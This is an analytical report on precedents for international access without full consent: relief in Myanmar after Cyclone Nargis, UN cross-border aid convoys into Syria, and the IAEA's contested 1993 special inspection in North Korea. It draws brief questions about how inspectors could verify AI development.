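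- Suspicion of the West. The leadership regarded humanitarian aid as a tool of Western policy. On the day of the storm the Security Council issued a statement on Myanmar's politics, and four days later President George W. Bush signed the award of a Congressional medal to the opposition leader, Aung San Suu Kyi.

Aid figures support the view that Myanmar's government had little experience with foreign aid. The country received about $4 of development aid per person in 2007, while Cambodia received $47 and Laos $65. A patient official from a neighbouring country could help the government understand how relief works. Its fear of an invasion was harder to remove, and foreign warships offshore made that fear worse.

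### The responsibility to protect

Kouchner based his appeal on the responsibility to protect, a doctrine that governments had adopted at the UN's World Summit in 2005. It gives every state a duty to protect its population from genocide, war crimes, ethnic cleansing and crimes against humanity. If a state manifestly fails to do so and peaceful means are inadequate, other states may act together through the Security Council, by force if necessary, though any permanent member can still veto such action.

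The international commission that coined the phrase "responsibility to protect" had wanted the doctrine to cover overwhelming natural disasters where a state could not cope or refused help. Governments deliberately left these out in 2005 and limited the doctrine to four crimes. Gareth Evans, who had co-chaired the commission, argued that if the generals obstructed aid gravely enough, their obstruction might itself be a crime against humanity, one of the four. This argument was stronger than Kouchner's critics allowed, because it concerned what the government did after the storm. Junk observes that the debate nevertheless shifted to whether natural disasters counted at all, which helped the government stall.

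Few states supported Kouchner, and even the French president, Nicolas Sarkozy, did not back him publicly. Britain's ambassador to the UN said that the doctrine did not apply to natural disasters, although the British foreign secretary wanted to keep every UN instrument available, including force. The United States was more open to delivering aid without permission but avoided the doctrine's name. China, Russia and South Africa replied that Myanmar posed no threat to international peace and that the region should handle the matter. China's representative pointed out that nobody had proposed intervening in France when a heatwave killed thousands of people there in 2003.

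France ended up asking the Security Council only for a briefing by John Holmes, the UN's emergency relief coordinator, and a statement calling for access. Junk writes that the Council agreed to the briefing but rejected the statement, whereas Belanger and Horsey write that other members rejected the briefing too. In either case, the Council did not order Myanmar to do anything.

Junk then traced the episode's effect on the doctrine through the records of the next two General Assembly sessions and interviews with diplomats and scholars in 2013. Governments cited Myanmar as an example of how not to use the doctrine, and he found nobody in those debates who defended Kouchner's use of it. A summary of a 2010 UN discussion of disaster law recorded that speakers had mentioned Myanmar as "a model to be avoided". Junk concludes that the failed appeal tied the doctrine firmly to the four crimes and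 made its limits clearer without weakening it.

The 2005 text had already set those limits, as Junk acknowledges, so Nargis confirmed a narrow reading more than it created one. His evidence that governments became more careful about invoking the doctrine is weaker. It comes mostly from interviews, and he found no clear sign of this caution in the General Assembly's records. The Council did authorise aid to Syria without its government's consent in 2014, but that was during a civil war.

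### How the Tripartite Core Group worked

The officials who issued visas and travel permits still had to act on Than Shwe's promise. Getting them to do so became the job of the Tripartite Core Group, which had three members each from ASEAN, the UN and Myanmar's government. *Charting a New Course* (Nicol-Woods and Kamal, 2010) describes how the group operated. It is ASEAN's own account, and Adelina Kamal had run the operation's coordinating office for its first six months, so it contains plenty of praise.

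A task force of senior officials from the ASEAN countries set the overall policy. The Core Group, chaired by government representative Kyaw Thu, handled daily business from Yangon and met at least once a week for the first three months. When an agency could not get a visa or a travel permit, the group's UN members could raise the problem directly with officials who could get it fixed.

The UN contributed staff, supplies and decades of experience. ASEAN had never run a large relief operation, but the generals trusted it because its members had agreed not to interfere in one another's affairs. Dan Baker, then the UN's acting humanitarian coordinator in Myanmar, said that ASEAN "supplied the cover" under which the government could accept international help. Than Shwe could admit foreigners at the request of his neighbours without appearing to give in to France or the United States.

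The government also had a financial reason to cooperate. At a conference in Yangon on 25 May, donors made increased funding conditional on access to the delta and a thorough assessment of what people needed. The Core Group organised that assessment in June, and its teams surveyed the affected areas with official support and without interference. A week after the storm, with little information, the UN had appealed for $187 million. After the assessment, it asked for $477 million and received $349 million, and donors gave another $256 million outside the appeal.

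The Core Group was good at settling procedural problems with visas, travel, taxes and exchange rates. It had much less success with sensitive policy questions, because only the top leadership could decide those, and they did not sit on the group. International charities had no seat either and had to go through the UN's coordinator. The improvement was also confined to the delta, where Belanger and Horsey found significantly more room for relief work than anywhere else in Myanmar. The arrangement ended in 2010.

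### Did pressure or engagement open the delta?

Three months after the storm, Holmes wrote in Dawn's *Lessons from Cyclone Nargis* (2008) that there had been no realistic alternative to persistent negotiation, and that nobody he had met in the operation thought another approach would have brought more aid more quickly. He left open the use of force after a natural disaster, but only as a last resort, when the alternative was mass death and suffering. Holmes was defending his own decisions, however, and the people he had met in the operation mostly worked within the same approach.

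Thomas Matussek, Germany's ambassador to the UN at the time, went further and told Junk that France's rhetoric had delayed aid "by several weeks". The dates make this doubtful, because only sixteen days passed between Kouchner's appeal and Than Shwe's promise. Visas were already being held up before Kouchner spoke, so French pressure may have prolonged the delay but did not start it.

The political scientist Jürgen Haacke, whose work Junk discusses, argued that talk of the responsibility to protect made the generals more responsive and was crucial in pushing ASEAN to act as a go-between. ASEAN's own account partly supports his argument. Singapore's foreign minister, George Yeo, who chaired the meeting of 19 May, recalled that some countries had sent warships and openly discussed the responsibility to protect, and that ASEAN had rallied around Myanmar. Several prominent outsiders had also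 urged ASEAN to broker an agreement.

Pressure therefore probably worked better on Myanmar's neighbours than on Myanmar. The neighbours had reason to fear a confrontation in their region, and they could offer the generals a way to avoid one. The warships achieved little. The government never let them land supplies, and according to Belanger and Horsey it viewed American relief flights more favourably once the ships had left. It eventually let 185 of those flights land at Yangon airport.

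The timing of the referendum complicates both explanations. Most of the country voted on 10 May, and the worst-hit townships voted on 24 May, the day after Than Shwe's promise. If the generals mainly wanted to keep foreigners away until the vote was over, they might have opened the delta at about that time regardless of what anyone else did. No published evidence from inside the leadership settles the question.

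Belanger and Horsey doubt that any other strategy would have opened the delta sooner, though they think less pressure might have made it easier to persuade the generals that the West had purely humanitarian aims. They also think air drops without permission would almost certainly have failed to meet people's needs and might have exposed them to retaliation by the army. That seems right, since the relief effort was short of experienced staff and working supply lines, which air drops could not have provided.

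The feared second wave of deaths did not come. Belanger and Horsey attribute this partly to luck, and also to the survivors' resilience, Burmese volunteers and donors, the agencies' local staff, and a government response that outsiders had underrated. But they say the delay still caused considerable suffering and raised the risk of more deaths. Patience looks wiser in hindsight than it could have on 7 May, when nobody knew how long the survivors would hold out. If cholera had spread through the delta, Kouchner's argument would probably have a better reputation today.

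### When a refusal is arbitrary

The International Law Commission, a body of experts that drafts treaties for the UN General Assembly, was already working on rules for disasters when Nargis struck, and it completed 18 draft articles in 2016. Article 10 gives the affected state the duty to protect people on its territory and the primary role in directing relief. The Commission chose the word "duty" because "responsibility" could be misunderstood "given its use in other contexts", presumably meaning the doctrine Kouchner had invoked. Under Article 11, a state must seek outside help to the extent that a disaster manifestly exceeds its capacity.

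Under Article 13, foreign aid requires the affected state's consent, but the state may not withhold that consent "arbitrarily". It must also answer offers in good time whenever possible.

Under the Commission's commentary, lawyers would have to judge case by case whether a refusal is arbitrary. A refusal is not arbitrary if the state can and will respond adequately by itself, if it has already accepted enough help from elsewhere, or if the offer breaks the articles' principles, such as neutrality. If an offer meets those principles and no other help is available, there is a strong inference that refusing it is arbitrary.

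Myanmar's conduct in 2008 would have been hard to judge by this test. The disaster plainly exceeded what the government could handle. The government had accepted foreign goods and some help from its neighbours, so it could have claimed that it was getting enough, although the agencies badly lacked experienced staff. It could also have argued that supplies on a warship, accompanied by talk of forced delivery, were not a neutral offer. That argument would not have applied to the visa applications of ordinary relief workers, which the government had failed to decide. But the requirement of a timely answer is qualified by "whenever possible" and sets no deadline.

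The draft also does not say who would judge a refusal, and it creates no court or committee to do so. Malaysia and Ireland raised this question while the Commission was still drafting, and the United Kingdom warned that arbitrariness would be difficult to establish.

Governments are now negotiating the draft, because the General Assembly decided in 2024 to turn it into a binding treaty. They could propose amendments until the end of 2025 and again until 15 May 2026. The Platform on Disaster Displacement (2026) counted 45 submissions by June. The United States sent its submission after a preparatory meeting that ended in September.

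Several of these governments want the affected state alone to decide whether to refuse help. China's *Proposed amendments to the draft articles on the protection of persons* would delete the ban on arbitrary refusal and make seeking help optional. China argues that the ban is vague, that other states could use it to interfere, and that it has little basis in existing law outside armed conflict. It also says the commentary does not explain how to recognise an arbitrary refusal. That goes too far, given the tests above, but China is right that the tests leave a great deal to the judgment of whoever applies them.

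Egypt's *Proposed preliminary amendments to the draft convention on protection of persons* would also delete the ban and change the affected state's role in relief from "primary" to "sole", but would keep the duty to seek help. Iran lists the ban among the provisions it wants to change, apparently to remove it. Syria fears that other states could use parts of the draft for political purposes, and wants the affected state to determine its needs and set the conditions for aid. Nigeria wants both sides to agree strictly on the terms of any assistance, but also wants the protection of disaster victims to be a legal obligation.

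Hardly anyone is asking for a right to deliver aid without consent. When the General Assembly's legal committee discussed the draft treaty in October 2025, delegations stressed that consent should be required, and the United Nations' *Protection of persons in the event of disasters* records only one view that the treaty should allow aid without it.

If China and Egypt succeed, a future government could leave relief workers waiting for visas, as Myanmar did, without breaking any express rule against refusal. If they fail, other states could call the refusal unlawful, which would give them a stronger position in negotiations but would not get relief workers into the country. The treaty conference is due to run from 25 January to 12 February 2027, with two more weeks in August if the delegates need them. The organisers had planned to hold it in Manila, but the United Nations has announced that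 it will move and that a new location is under consideration.

Myanmar admitted foreign relief workers through a body that included its neighbours and its own officials. Could a regional or mixed body also make AI inspectors acceptable, even though they would be checking the host's claims and the host may have something to hide?

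## Aid to Syria across borders without government consent

Foreign governments discussed delivering aid to Myanmar without permission but never did, whereas the UN delivered aid to Syria this way from July 2014 to July 2023. Under the Security Council's authority, its trucks carried relief from Turkey, Jordan and Iraq into opposition-held areas. The UN told the Syrian government about each convoy but did not need its agreement. *The United Nations Security Council and Humanitarian Operations in Syria* (2022), a legal study from the Diakonia International Humanitarian Law Centre, describes this as the only time the Council has imposed relief operations on a state.

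### How the Council came to override the government

When Syria's civil war began in 2011, the UN agencies in the country mostly did development work, in close cooperation with the government. Relief organisations therefore had to ask for permission in the middle of a war. The Diakonia centre thinks officials were reluctant to grant it partly because they had little experience of aid workers who refused to take direction. But their reluctance was also strategic, because the government expected civilians who went without aid to stop supporting the opposition.

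The Council increased the pressure on Syria in stages. In October 2013 it urged Syria to issue visas and permits faster and to let aid cross its borders where appropriate. In February 2014 it demanded access in Resolution 2139, which legally obliged Syria to consent. Conditions did not improve, and on 14 July 2014 the Council unanimously adopted Resolution 2165, which removed the need for consent.

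According to The Japan Times' *Syria warns United Nations aid delivery without consent attack* (2014), Syria had warned in June that aid without its consent would amount to an attack, which suggested that it might retaliate against convoys. Russia and China voted for the resolution after more than a month of negotiation. The Moscow Times (2014) reported that the drafters had weakened a threat of sanctions to win their votes. In the resolution, the Council "affirms" rather than "decides" that it will take further measures against anyone who disobeys, so it would have needed a second resolution to punish Syria.

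In *Resolution 2165 (2014)*, the UN Security Council authorized aid deliveries into Syria through four border crossings: Bab al-Hawa and Bab al-Salam from Turkey, Al-Ramtha from Jordan and Al Yarubiyah from Iraq. The resolution also covered crossings "already in use". The Council found that the humanitarian situation threatened peace and security in the region and recalled that UN members must carry out its decisions, but it did not mention Chapter VII. The authorization would expire after 180 days unless the Council renewed it.

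### How a convoy crossed the border

A review by the United Nations (2018) sets out the procedure:

1. The UN agencies submitted their shipment plans to the UN's humanitarian office, OCHA, 72 hours before departure.
2. The UN sent the Syrian government a diplomatic note 48 hours before departure. It listed the expected dates, the crossing, the goods, the number of trucks, the agency that owned the goods and the district they were going to.
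3. On the day, workers at the border moved the goods onto Syrian trucks. UN monitors watched the loading, compared the goods with the load list and checked items at random, sometimes with metal detectors. They also accompanied customs officers during their checks.
4. In Jordan the loaded trucks stood overnight, so the monitors put seals and tamper-evident tape on them and checked the seals in the morning. In Turkey the monitors accompanied the trucks to the crossing.
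5. Once the trucks were in Syria, the UN sent the government a second note confirming that the cargo was humanitarian.

The monitors could ask to halt the loading if something looked wrong, but by May 2020 they had never needed to. In 2018 the monitoring body had 41 staff and cost $3.5 million a year. Syria had taken part in the talks to set it up and insisted on staff from countries it considered neutral.

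The monitors worked only in the neighbouring countries, with those countries' consent. Inside Syria, the UN relied on Syrian partner organisations and hired observers, who sent back photographs marked with the time and place. Syrian officials complained to the UN's reviewers that "no one knew" where the goods went, and said that terrorists received them. The UN had found small-scale diversion by armed groups and local authorities, but no large or systematic diversion. Its evidence was reasonably good, but the UN conceded that nobody managing an operation from abroad can verify with certainty how aid is used.

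### Where the government's consent still mattered

Resolution 2165 also allowed convoys to cross the front line inside Syria, from government territory into opposition areas. No agency tried this without the government's permission, because soldiers at the checkpoints would have stopped the trucks or done worse. Even when the government approved convoys, officials removed supplies from them, including more than 600,000 medical items in 2017. The Council's authority was enough at the borders because the government had lost control of the land on the Syrian side.

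The government also influenced the UN's conduct in areas outside government control. Some agencies ran their whole Syrian operation from Damascus, where officials could refuse them visas, expel their staff or hold up their other deliveries. The Diakonia centre gives this as one reason why the UN sent goods but hardly any staff across the border, although the resolution did not exclude staff. Other reasons were fighting, the risk of kidnapping and limits set by Turkey and Jordan.

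In February 2023, after a severe earthquake, Syria itself opened Bab al-Salam and a third Turkish crossing, Al Ra'ee, to the UN. UN staff then crossed far more often, and later that year the United Nations (2023) counted 170 missions through those two crossings since mid-February. The earthquake had made visits more urgent, so Syria's consent was probably not the only reason for the increase. Still, tens of thousands of trucks but very few UN staff had entered under the Council's order.

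### From four crossings to none

The Council first renewed the authority without difficulty, but from 2017 some members began to abstain.

| Decision | Named crossings | Length | Votes for, against, abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2014 | 4 | 6 months | 15, 0, 0 |
| Three renewals, 2014 to 2016 | 4 | 12 months each | 15, 0, 0 each time |
| 2017 | 4 | 12 months | 12, 0, 3 |
| 2018 | 4 | 12 months | 13, 0, 2 |
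| January 2020 | 2 | 6 months | 11, 0, 4 |
| July 2020 | 1 | 12 months | 12, 0, 3 |
| July 2021 | 1 | 12 months, though Russia read it as 6 plus 6 | 15, 0, 0 |
| July 2022 | 1 | 6 months | Passed after rival drafts failed |
| January 2023 | 1 | 6 months | 15, 0, 0 |
| July 2023 | 1 | 9 months proposed | 13, 1, 1; Russia's veto blocked it |

Russia and China argued that deliveries without the government's consent were an extraordinary measure and that aid should go through government-held territory as soon as possible. Russia added that the government was winning back border areas. This was true of Al-Ramtha, which the UN had stopped using in 2018 after government forces retook the Syrian side. But Al Yarubiyah and Bab al-Salam were still in use when the Council stopped authorizing them in 2020.

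The expiry date favoured Russia. The whole authority ended if the Council did nothing, so Russia could narrow it without a majority by blocking renewal until the other members accepted fewer crossings or a shorter term. If the resolution had had no expiry date, the other permanent members could have vetoed any attempt to end the authority, but Russia and China would probably not have voted for such a resolution in 2014.

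After losing the Al Yarubiyah crossing, the UN again needed permission to deliver medical supplies to the north-east, because they had to come through government territory. A second review by the United Nations (2020) explains that each agency in a convoy needed a signed letter from the health ministry, which usually took a week, and then further approvals from the ministry and the security services at the warehouse. By May 2020 the World Health Organization had not obtained all the approvals for a single road convoy, although it had sent three shipments by air. UN supplies that year had reached 33 of the 107 hospitals, health centres and mobile clinics that the Iraqi route used to support.

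Meanwhile, the operation in the north-west was growing. About 20,000 trucks had crossed by April 2018 and about 36,000 by April 2020. In March 2020 alone, after fighting had displaced almost a million people, 1,486 trucks crossed and food aid reached 1.8 million people. By the July 2023 vote, the operation was helping 2.7 million people a month, according to the American ambassador in the UN's meeting record, *Security Council Rejects Two Draft Resolutions Aimed at Renewing Cross-Border Humanitarian Operations*.

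Brazil and Switzerland, which drafted the 2023 renewal, first proposed twelve months, then nine. Russia insisted on six, but its own draft received only two votes in favour, and France, the United Kingdom and the United States voted against it. France objected that six months would leave Syria in uncertainty in midwinter.

Russia had vetoed draft resolutions on cross-border aid four times since 2019, and each time Council members had then reached a compromise. *In Hindsight* (2023), from the monitoring organisation Security Council Report, notes that this time Russia did not appear willing to continue negotiating. A likely reason is that Syria had already opened two crossings itself, which Russia's ambassador mentioned in the debate. These crossings let Russia end the Council's authorisation without seeming to cut off aid entirely.

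### Entry by permission

Two days after the veto, Syria gave the UN permission to use Bab al-Hawa for six months, "in full cooperation and coordination" with the government. Its conditions were that the UN not communicate with groups that Syria designated as terrorist, and that the Red Cross and the Syrian Arab Red Crescent supervise the distribution of aid.

OCHA accepted the permission as a lawful basis for deliveries but objected to both conditions. The UN could not operate safely without talking to the groups that controlled the area, and neither of the proposed supervisors was present there. After further talks with the government, the UN sent its first convoy since the lapse through Bab al-Hawa on 19 September. The convoy had 17 trucks, according to AFP's *UN aid deliveries resume via rebel-held Syria border crossing* (2023). Bab al-Hawa, the main route, had been closed to the UN for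 ten weeks, although trucks kept using the other two crossings.

All three crossings now depended on permissions that the government renewed for limited periods. The UN's access still had an expiry date, but a party to the war now controlled it. TIMEP's *The New Cross-Border Predicament in Syria* (2023) warned that the government could refuse consent whenever aid organisations did not meet its conditions.

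OCHA's *United Nations Cross-Border Transshipments 2014* records 58,955 trucks crossing under the Security Council's authority and another 6,124 crossing with government consent from July 2023 to the end of 2025. Only 807 of these crossed in 2024, little more than half the number that crossed in March 2020 alone. The need for consent may not explain the whole fall, since donors had also begun to pledge less money for Syria.

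The government that had imposed the conditions fell in December 2024. In 2025, under the new authorities, 3,465 trucks crossed and aid reached about 399,000 people a month. The UN ended the operation on 31 December 2025 because the border had reopened to commercial traffic and supplies could come in by ordinary routes. Since January 2026, aid has had a priority lane at the Turkish border, according to the Logistics Cluster's *Syria Meeting Minutes, Damascus, 4 June 2026* (2026).

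### Did the UN need the resolution?

In March 2013 the UN's chief lawyer, Patricia O'Brien, told colleagues that the UN needed the Syrian government's approval for any new operation in the country, including in areas it did not control. In an open letter in The Guardian (2014), a group of international lawyers called this reading of the law too cautious. They wrote that there was "no legal barrier" to UN convoys, for three reasons. The UN's aid was neutral and impartial. Opposition groups held much of the territory, so their consent was enough. The government was withholding its consent arbitrarily, which the law of war forbids, so the UN could lawfully go in without it.

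The UN rejected the lawyers' argument the next day and said it would need a stronger Council resolution, according to Reuters' *UN says needs Syrian government consent for crossborder aid deliveries* (2014). In *Strong Words, Weak Arguments*, Modirzadeh (2014) answered the letter in detail. The Geneva Conventions let an impartial body offer its services to all sides in a civil war, but do not specify whose acceptance is enough. She argued that even if an armed group can admit aid workers already in the country, it cannot authorise outsiders to cross an international border. In her view, an unlawful refusal puts the state in breach but does not give the UN a right to enter, and the Council has to decide how to respond.

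She also thought the letter ignored the danger to relief workers, who are unarmed and depend on negotiation to pass through a war. "They are not commandos," she wrote, and it would not have been surprising if Syrian forces had attacked convoys that entered without consent. She thought UN agencies should not have to decide on their own whether to enter that way.

The dispute continued as the Council's authority shrank. The American Relief Coalition for Syria (2022) cited the International Court of Justice for the view that truly impartial aid can never violate sovereignty. Amnesty International's *Syria* (2023) noted that OCHA had argued in 2016 that a state's sovereignty may give way temporarily if the state arbitrarily rejects life-saving aid. The Diakonia centre agreed with Modirzadeh on UN convoys, but saw no breach of international law when private charities crossed without consent or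 when governments and the UN funded them.

I find this middle position the most convincing. Charities did work without the Council. In 2017 they delivered about 80% of the humanitarian aid that crossed into Syria, although the resolution also gave some of them cover. The UN could therefore have kept funding its charity partners in the north-east after the Council dropped Al Yarubiyah in 2020, but it stopped, while other donors continued.

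Whatever the law allowed, UN agencies would not cross into Syria without authority from either the Security Council or the Syrian government. The UN sent no convoys without Syria's consent before July 2014. It stopped using the Al Yarubiyah crossing as soon as the Council removed it from the list of authorized crossings, and in July 2023 it stopped using Bab al-Hawa until Syria gave permission. Just Security's *The UN Has Options Beyond the Security Council for Cross-Border Aid to Syria* argues that Resolution 2165 reinforced this practice by leading people to assume that aid without a resolution was illegal.

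Any permanent member of the Security Council can veto an authority each time it comes up for renewal. The permanent members include the United States and China, the leaders in AI computing. Could an AI agreement instead let inspectors keep their access until the parties vote to end it?

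## North Korea and the special inspection of 1993

North Korea's safeguards agreement with the IAEA had no expiry date, but North Korea could end it by leaving the NPT on three months' notice. In February 1993 the IAEA demanded access to two undeclared sites, and a month later North Korea gave notice that it would leave the treaty.

North Korea joined the NPT in December 1985, but its safeguards agreement came into force only in April 1992. By then the country had run a small reactor at Yongbyon, about 100 kilometres north of Pyongyang, for six years without inspection. It gave the agency its first declaration on 4 May 1992, and inspectors began checking the declaration that month.

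### What the samples showed

Plutonium forms in a reactor's uranium fuel. To get it out, a state has to dissolve the used fuel and separate the plutonium chemically, which leaves a lot of radioactive waste. North Korea said it had done this only once, in the spring of 1990, at its unfinished separation plant, the Radiochemical Laboratory. By its account, it had processed a few damaged fuel rods and obtained about 100 grams of plutonium, too little for even a crude bomb.

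The inspectors sampled the plutonium and the waste, and took wipes from inside the glove boxes, the sealed cabinets where technicians handle plutonium. *North Korean Plutonium Production* (Albright, 1994) explains what the agency's laboratories concluded from these samples.

They began by dating the plutonium. One form of it, plutonium-241, decays into americium-241 with a half-life of about 14.3 years. Separation removes the americium, which then builds up again from zero, so the amount present works as a clock. After t years the ratio of americium-241 to the remaining plutonium-241 is

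2^(t/14.3) − 1,

or about 5% after one year, 10% after two and 16% after three. If North Korea had separated plutonium only in 1990, all the glove-box samples should have had roughly the same ratio. They pointed instead to separate operations in 1989, 1990 and 1991.

The laboratories also compared the plutonium with the waste. The longer fuel stays in a reactor, the larger the share of plutonium-240 in its plutonium, and the traces left in the waste should have the same mix as the plutonium separated from it. The two mixes differed, so North Korea had apparently processed other fuel as well, and there should have been more plutonium and more waste than it had declared. Hans Blix, the IAEA's Director General, told the Security Council that the plutonium and the waste were like "two gloves which don't match" (IAEA, 1993).

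The samples could not show how much plutonium was missing. If the extra fuel came from a small research reactor supplied by the Soviet Union, at most a few tens of grams were missing. If it came from the newer reactor, the missing amount could be several kilograms. Albright put the possible total at 6 to 13 kilograms, enough for one or perhaps two weapons, but warned that such estimates might be high because no analyst wanted to be caught guessing too low.

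North Korea replied that waste from a 1975 experiment had mixed with newer waste, and that the agency had misjudged how the reactor had irradiated its fuel. Some American and IAEA officials thought this explanation could account for a few of the discrepancies. But it could not explain the glove boxes, and North Korea produced few operating records to support it.

### Two waste sites

A few kilograms of plutonium are no bigger than a fist, so a state can hide them almost anywhere. But separating one kilogram leaves about 200 cubic metres of waste, according to Blix, and the state has to put that waste in a purpose-built store. At that rate, separating 6 to 13 kilograms would leave 1,200 to 2,600 cubic metres, and the larger figure is about the volume of an Olympic swimming pool. Samples from the store could show which fuel the waste came from, and the volume of waste would help to show whether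 the missing plutonium amounted to grams or kilograms.

When the inspections began, North Korea invited agency officials to visit any site, declared or not. In September 1992 two officials used the invitation to visit a building about 150 metres from the Radiochemical Laboratory. They found a single storey under military control, with some military equipment inside. The agency later received American satellite pictures showing that the building originally had two storeys and that earth now covered the lower one. Earlier pictures also showed trenches between the building and the laboratory, apparently for pipes.

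The second site was in the open. Its pattern of round and square holes in concrete was typical of waste stores at Soviet-supplied research reactors, and the agency knew of a very similar one outside Baghdad. The North Koreans had covered the site with earth, removed the road and planted trees and shrubs. The nearby waste store they had declared was new and hardly used.

### From request to withdrawal

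Blix first sought access without a formal demand. At a meeting in Vienna that ended on 1 December 1992, he asked for a visit under North Korea's own invitation, with permission to take samples, because he thought North Korea would accept this more easily than a special inspection. The North Korean atomic energy minister, Choi Hak Gun, answered that taking samples on such a visit would not be "normal". A mission to Pyongyang in January and nearly two weeks of talks by an inspection team also made no progress.

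On 9 February 1993 Blix requested a special inspection because North Korea's information and explanations were not adequate for the IAEA to do its job. North Korea had to agree to the visit, but if it objected, the Board of Governors could call on it to comply without waiting for arbitration. The IAEA's *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993) reprints these rules.

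The Board took up the request at a meeting that began on 22 February, where Blix's staff showed it the satellite pictures in a closed session. The agency had long kept its distance from intelligence services, but the discovery of Iraq's secret nuclear programme after the Gulf War changed that. In the Los Angeles Times' *U.N. Nuclear Inspection* (January 1992), the veteran inspector Leslie Thorne said that if he had hinted at receiving such information eighteen months earlier, "my neck would have been wrung". On 25 February the Board declared, without a vote, that access to the two sites was essential and urgent, and gave Blix a month to report back.

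North Korea refused on several grounds:

- The sites were military and had nothing to do with nuclear work. If it opened them, the United States would "demand the opening of one military site today and another tomorrow".
- The agency was biased. It had relied on intelligence that North Korea called fabricated, from a country with which it was still formally in conflict, and had ignored its demand for inspections of American bases in South Korea.
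- The United States and South Korea had resumed Team Spirit, a large annual military exercise that North Korea regarded as a rehearsal for nuclear war. It declared a "state of semi-war" from 9 March and said it could not consider receiving inspectors in those circumstances.

North Korea's complaint about intelligence deserved an answer, since the United States was its adversary and had chosen which pictures to hand over. But the agency's doubts had started in July 1992 with its own samples, before it had any pictures of the two sites. Blix offered to discuss ways to protect military secrets during the visit, as long as inspectors could take samples. North Korea did not accept the offer.

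On 12 March North Korea announced that it was leaving the NPT to defend its "supreme interests". Blix replied the same day that the safeguards agreement stayed in force until the three-month notice period for withdrawal ended. Four days later Choi wrote that North Korea "cannot receive the Agency inspection teams". On 1 April the Board found that North Korea was in breach of its agreement and that the agency could not verify that no nuclear material had gone into weapons. It reported both findings to the Security Council. On 11 May the Council called on North Korea to comply but imposed no penalty. The vote was thirteen to none, with China and Pakistan abstaining, according to a United Nations account.

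On 11 June, one day before the withdrawal would have taken effect, North Korea suspended it. WISE International, an anti-nuclear organisation, reported the legal dispute that followed. North Korea maintained that it had left the treaty and had only suspended the effect of leaving while it talked to the United States. The IAEA held that North Korea was still a party to the treaty and had to allow full inspections.

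The agency got a fraction of the access it sought. The IAEA's *Implementation of the Agreement Between the Agency and the Democratic People's Republic* (1993) records that, before an inspection in August, North Korea offered to let the team replace only tapes and batteries in the surveillance equipment, then issued the visas late. In September its officials told the agency to apologise, cancel the Board's resolutions and hold the responsible staff to account.

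### The freeze of 1994

The fuel in the reactor offered another way to test the declaration. North Korea said that nearly all of it had been there since the reactor started in 1986. The agency could have checked whether an earlier load had gone to the separation plant by measuring a few hundred rods from known positions. In May 1994 North Korea began unloading the fuel before the agency's safeguards measures were in place, and did so faster than American and IAEA officials had expected. It offered samples from the storage pond, but by then nobody could tell which part of the reactor a rod had come from. On 2 June the agency declared that it could no longer select the right rods.

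Albright estimated that the unloaded fuel contained about 25 kilograms of plutonium, give or take 8, enough for four or five weapons if North Korea separated it. The United States sought sanctions in the Security Council, but China and Japan opposed them. On 10 June the IAEA's Board cut off technical aid worth about $250,000 a year, and three days later North Korea withdrew from the agency. Former President Jimmy Carter, who feared that sanctions would make war more likely, then went to Pyongyang and met the North Korean leader, Kim Il Sung. Within days North Korea agreed to freeze its programme while negotiations continued.

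The negotiations produced the Agreed Framework, which the United States and North Korea signed on 21 October 1994. North Korea would stop running and building its reactors, close the separation plant and eventually dismantle them all. In return, an international consortium would build two reactors less suited to making weapons material, with a combined output of about 2,000 megawatts. Until the first was ready, North Korea would receive heavy oil, rising to 500,000 tons a year (Atomic Archive, *Agreed Framework*, 1994). IAEA inspectors would live at Yongbyon and monitor the freeze.

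The agreement postponed the question that had started the crisis. North Korea did not have to satisfy the agency about its past nuclear activities until shortly before the consortium delivered key nuclear components, a delivery later scheduled for mid-2005. The IAEA's *Fact Sheet on DPRK Nuclear Safeguards* (2002) estimates that checking the 1992 declaration would take three to four years, so the work had to start by about 2002. After 17 rounds of technical talks, North Korea had not agreed even to discuss a programme for this work.

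### Expulsions and nuclear tests

In October 2002 the United States announced that North Korean officials had admitted to a programme to enrich uranium, the other route to a bomb. The consortium stopped the oil deliveries. On 12 December North Korea said it was ending the freeze, ten days later it began cutting the agency's seals, and on 27 December it ordered the inspectors out.

In January 2003 North Korea declared that its withdrawal from the NPT would take effect the next day. It counted the notice period from its 1993 notice of withdrawal, which it had suspended with one day left to run. Other governments disputed this calculation, but they had lost the three months' notice that the treaty was supposed to give them.

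North Korea tested its first nuclear device in October 2006. Inspectors returned to Yongbyon in 2007 under a new agreement to shut the plants down, but North Korea expelled them again in April 2009 and tested a second device a month later. By 2010 it had separated 30 to 50 kilograms of plutonium, according to the Congressional Research Service's *North Korea's Nuclear Weapons* (2010). It carried out four more nuclear tests between 2013 and 2017.

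The agency now relies on satellite images and public information. It could tell that North Korea had started another extension to a uranium enrichment plant at Yongbyon in mid-September 2026 and finished its exterior by late October, according to ABC News' *North Korea is expanding its original uranium enrichment facility* (2026). The Radiochemical Laboratory is still operating, according to the European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 6* (2026).

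### Why special inspections are rare

The IAEA has formally invoked special inspections in only one other country, Romania, whose new government requested one in May 1992 to look into plutonium experiments under the communist dictator Nicolae Ceaușescu. Blix reported the results in September, and hardly anyone noticed. North Korea is therefore the only state on which the agency has tried to impose a special inspection.

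The Board had decided during its reforms after the Gulf War that special inspections should happen "in rare occasions only". Heinonen objects that people came to read this as a reason never to hold one. He argues that such inspections are rare because most states cooperate, and that the agency should use them whenever a state does not. His successor as head of inspections, Herman Nackaerts, seemed to agree, calling them "a normal tool" in Mail & Guardian's *UN nuclear agency mulls more ‘special inspections’* (2010).

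In September 2007 Israel bombed a building at Dair Alzour, in Syria, that looked like an unfinished reactor. The IAEA found uranium particles there, but Syria denied it access to the people, records and related sites that might have explained them. An article from the Carnegie Endowment (2009) called for a special inspection and attributed the agency's hesitation to the crisis that followed its demand for one in North Korea. Yukiya Amano, who became Director General at the end of 2009, told VOA that a special inspection was "one of the options", but he continued to make voluntary requests. The agency had still not demanded a special inspection when its Board reported Syria to the Security Council in 2011, and the Council took no action.

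Syria's government fell in December 2024, and the new authorities gave the agency unrestricted access in June 2025 (Arms Control Today, 2025). Inspectors excavated the bombed site the following summer, and in September 2026 the agency confirmed that it had been a reactor under construction. They also found about 73 tonnes of uranium metal at a connected location, 55 tonnes of it already made into fuel rods (Murphy, *IAEA reports progress in Syria investigation, none in Iran*, 2026). The agency's chief said the reactor had been nearly complete and could have produced material for weapons (Al-Monitor, *Secret Assad-era Syrian nuclear reactor was almost complete*, 2026).

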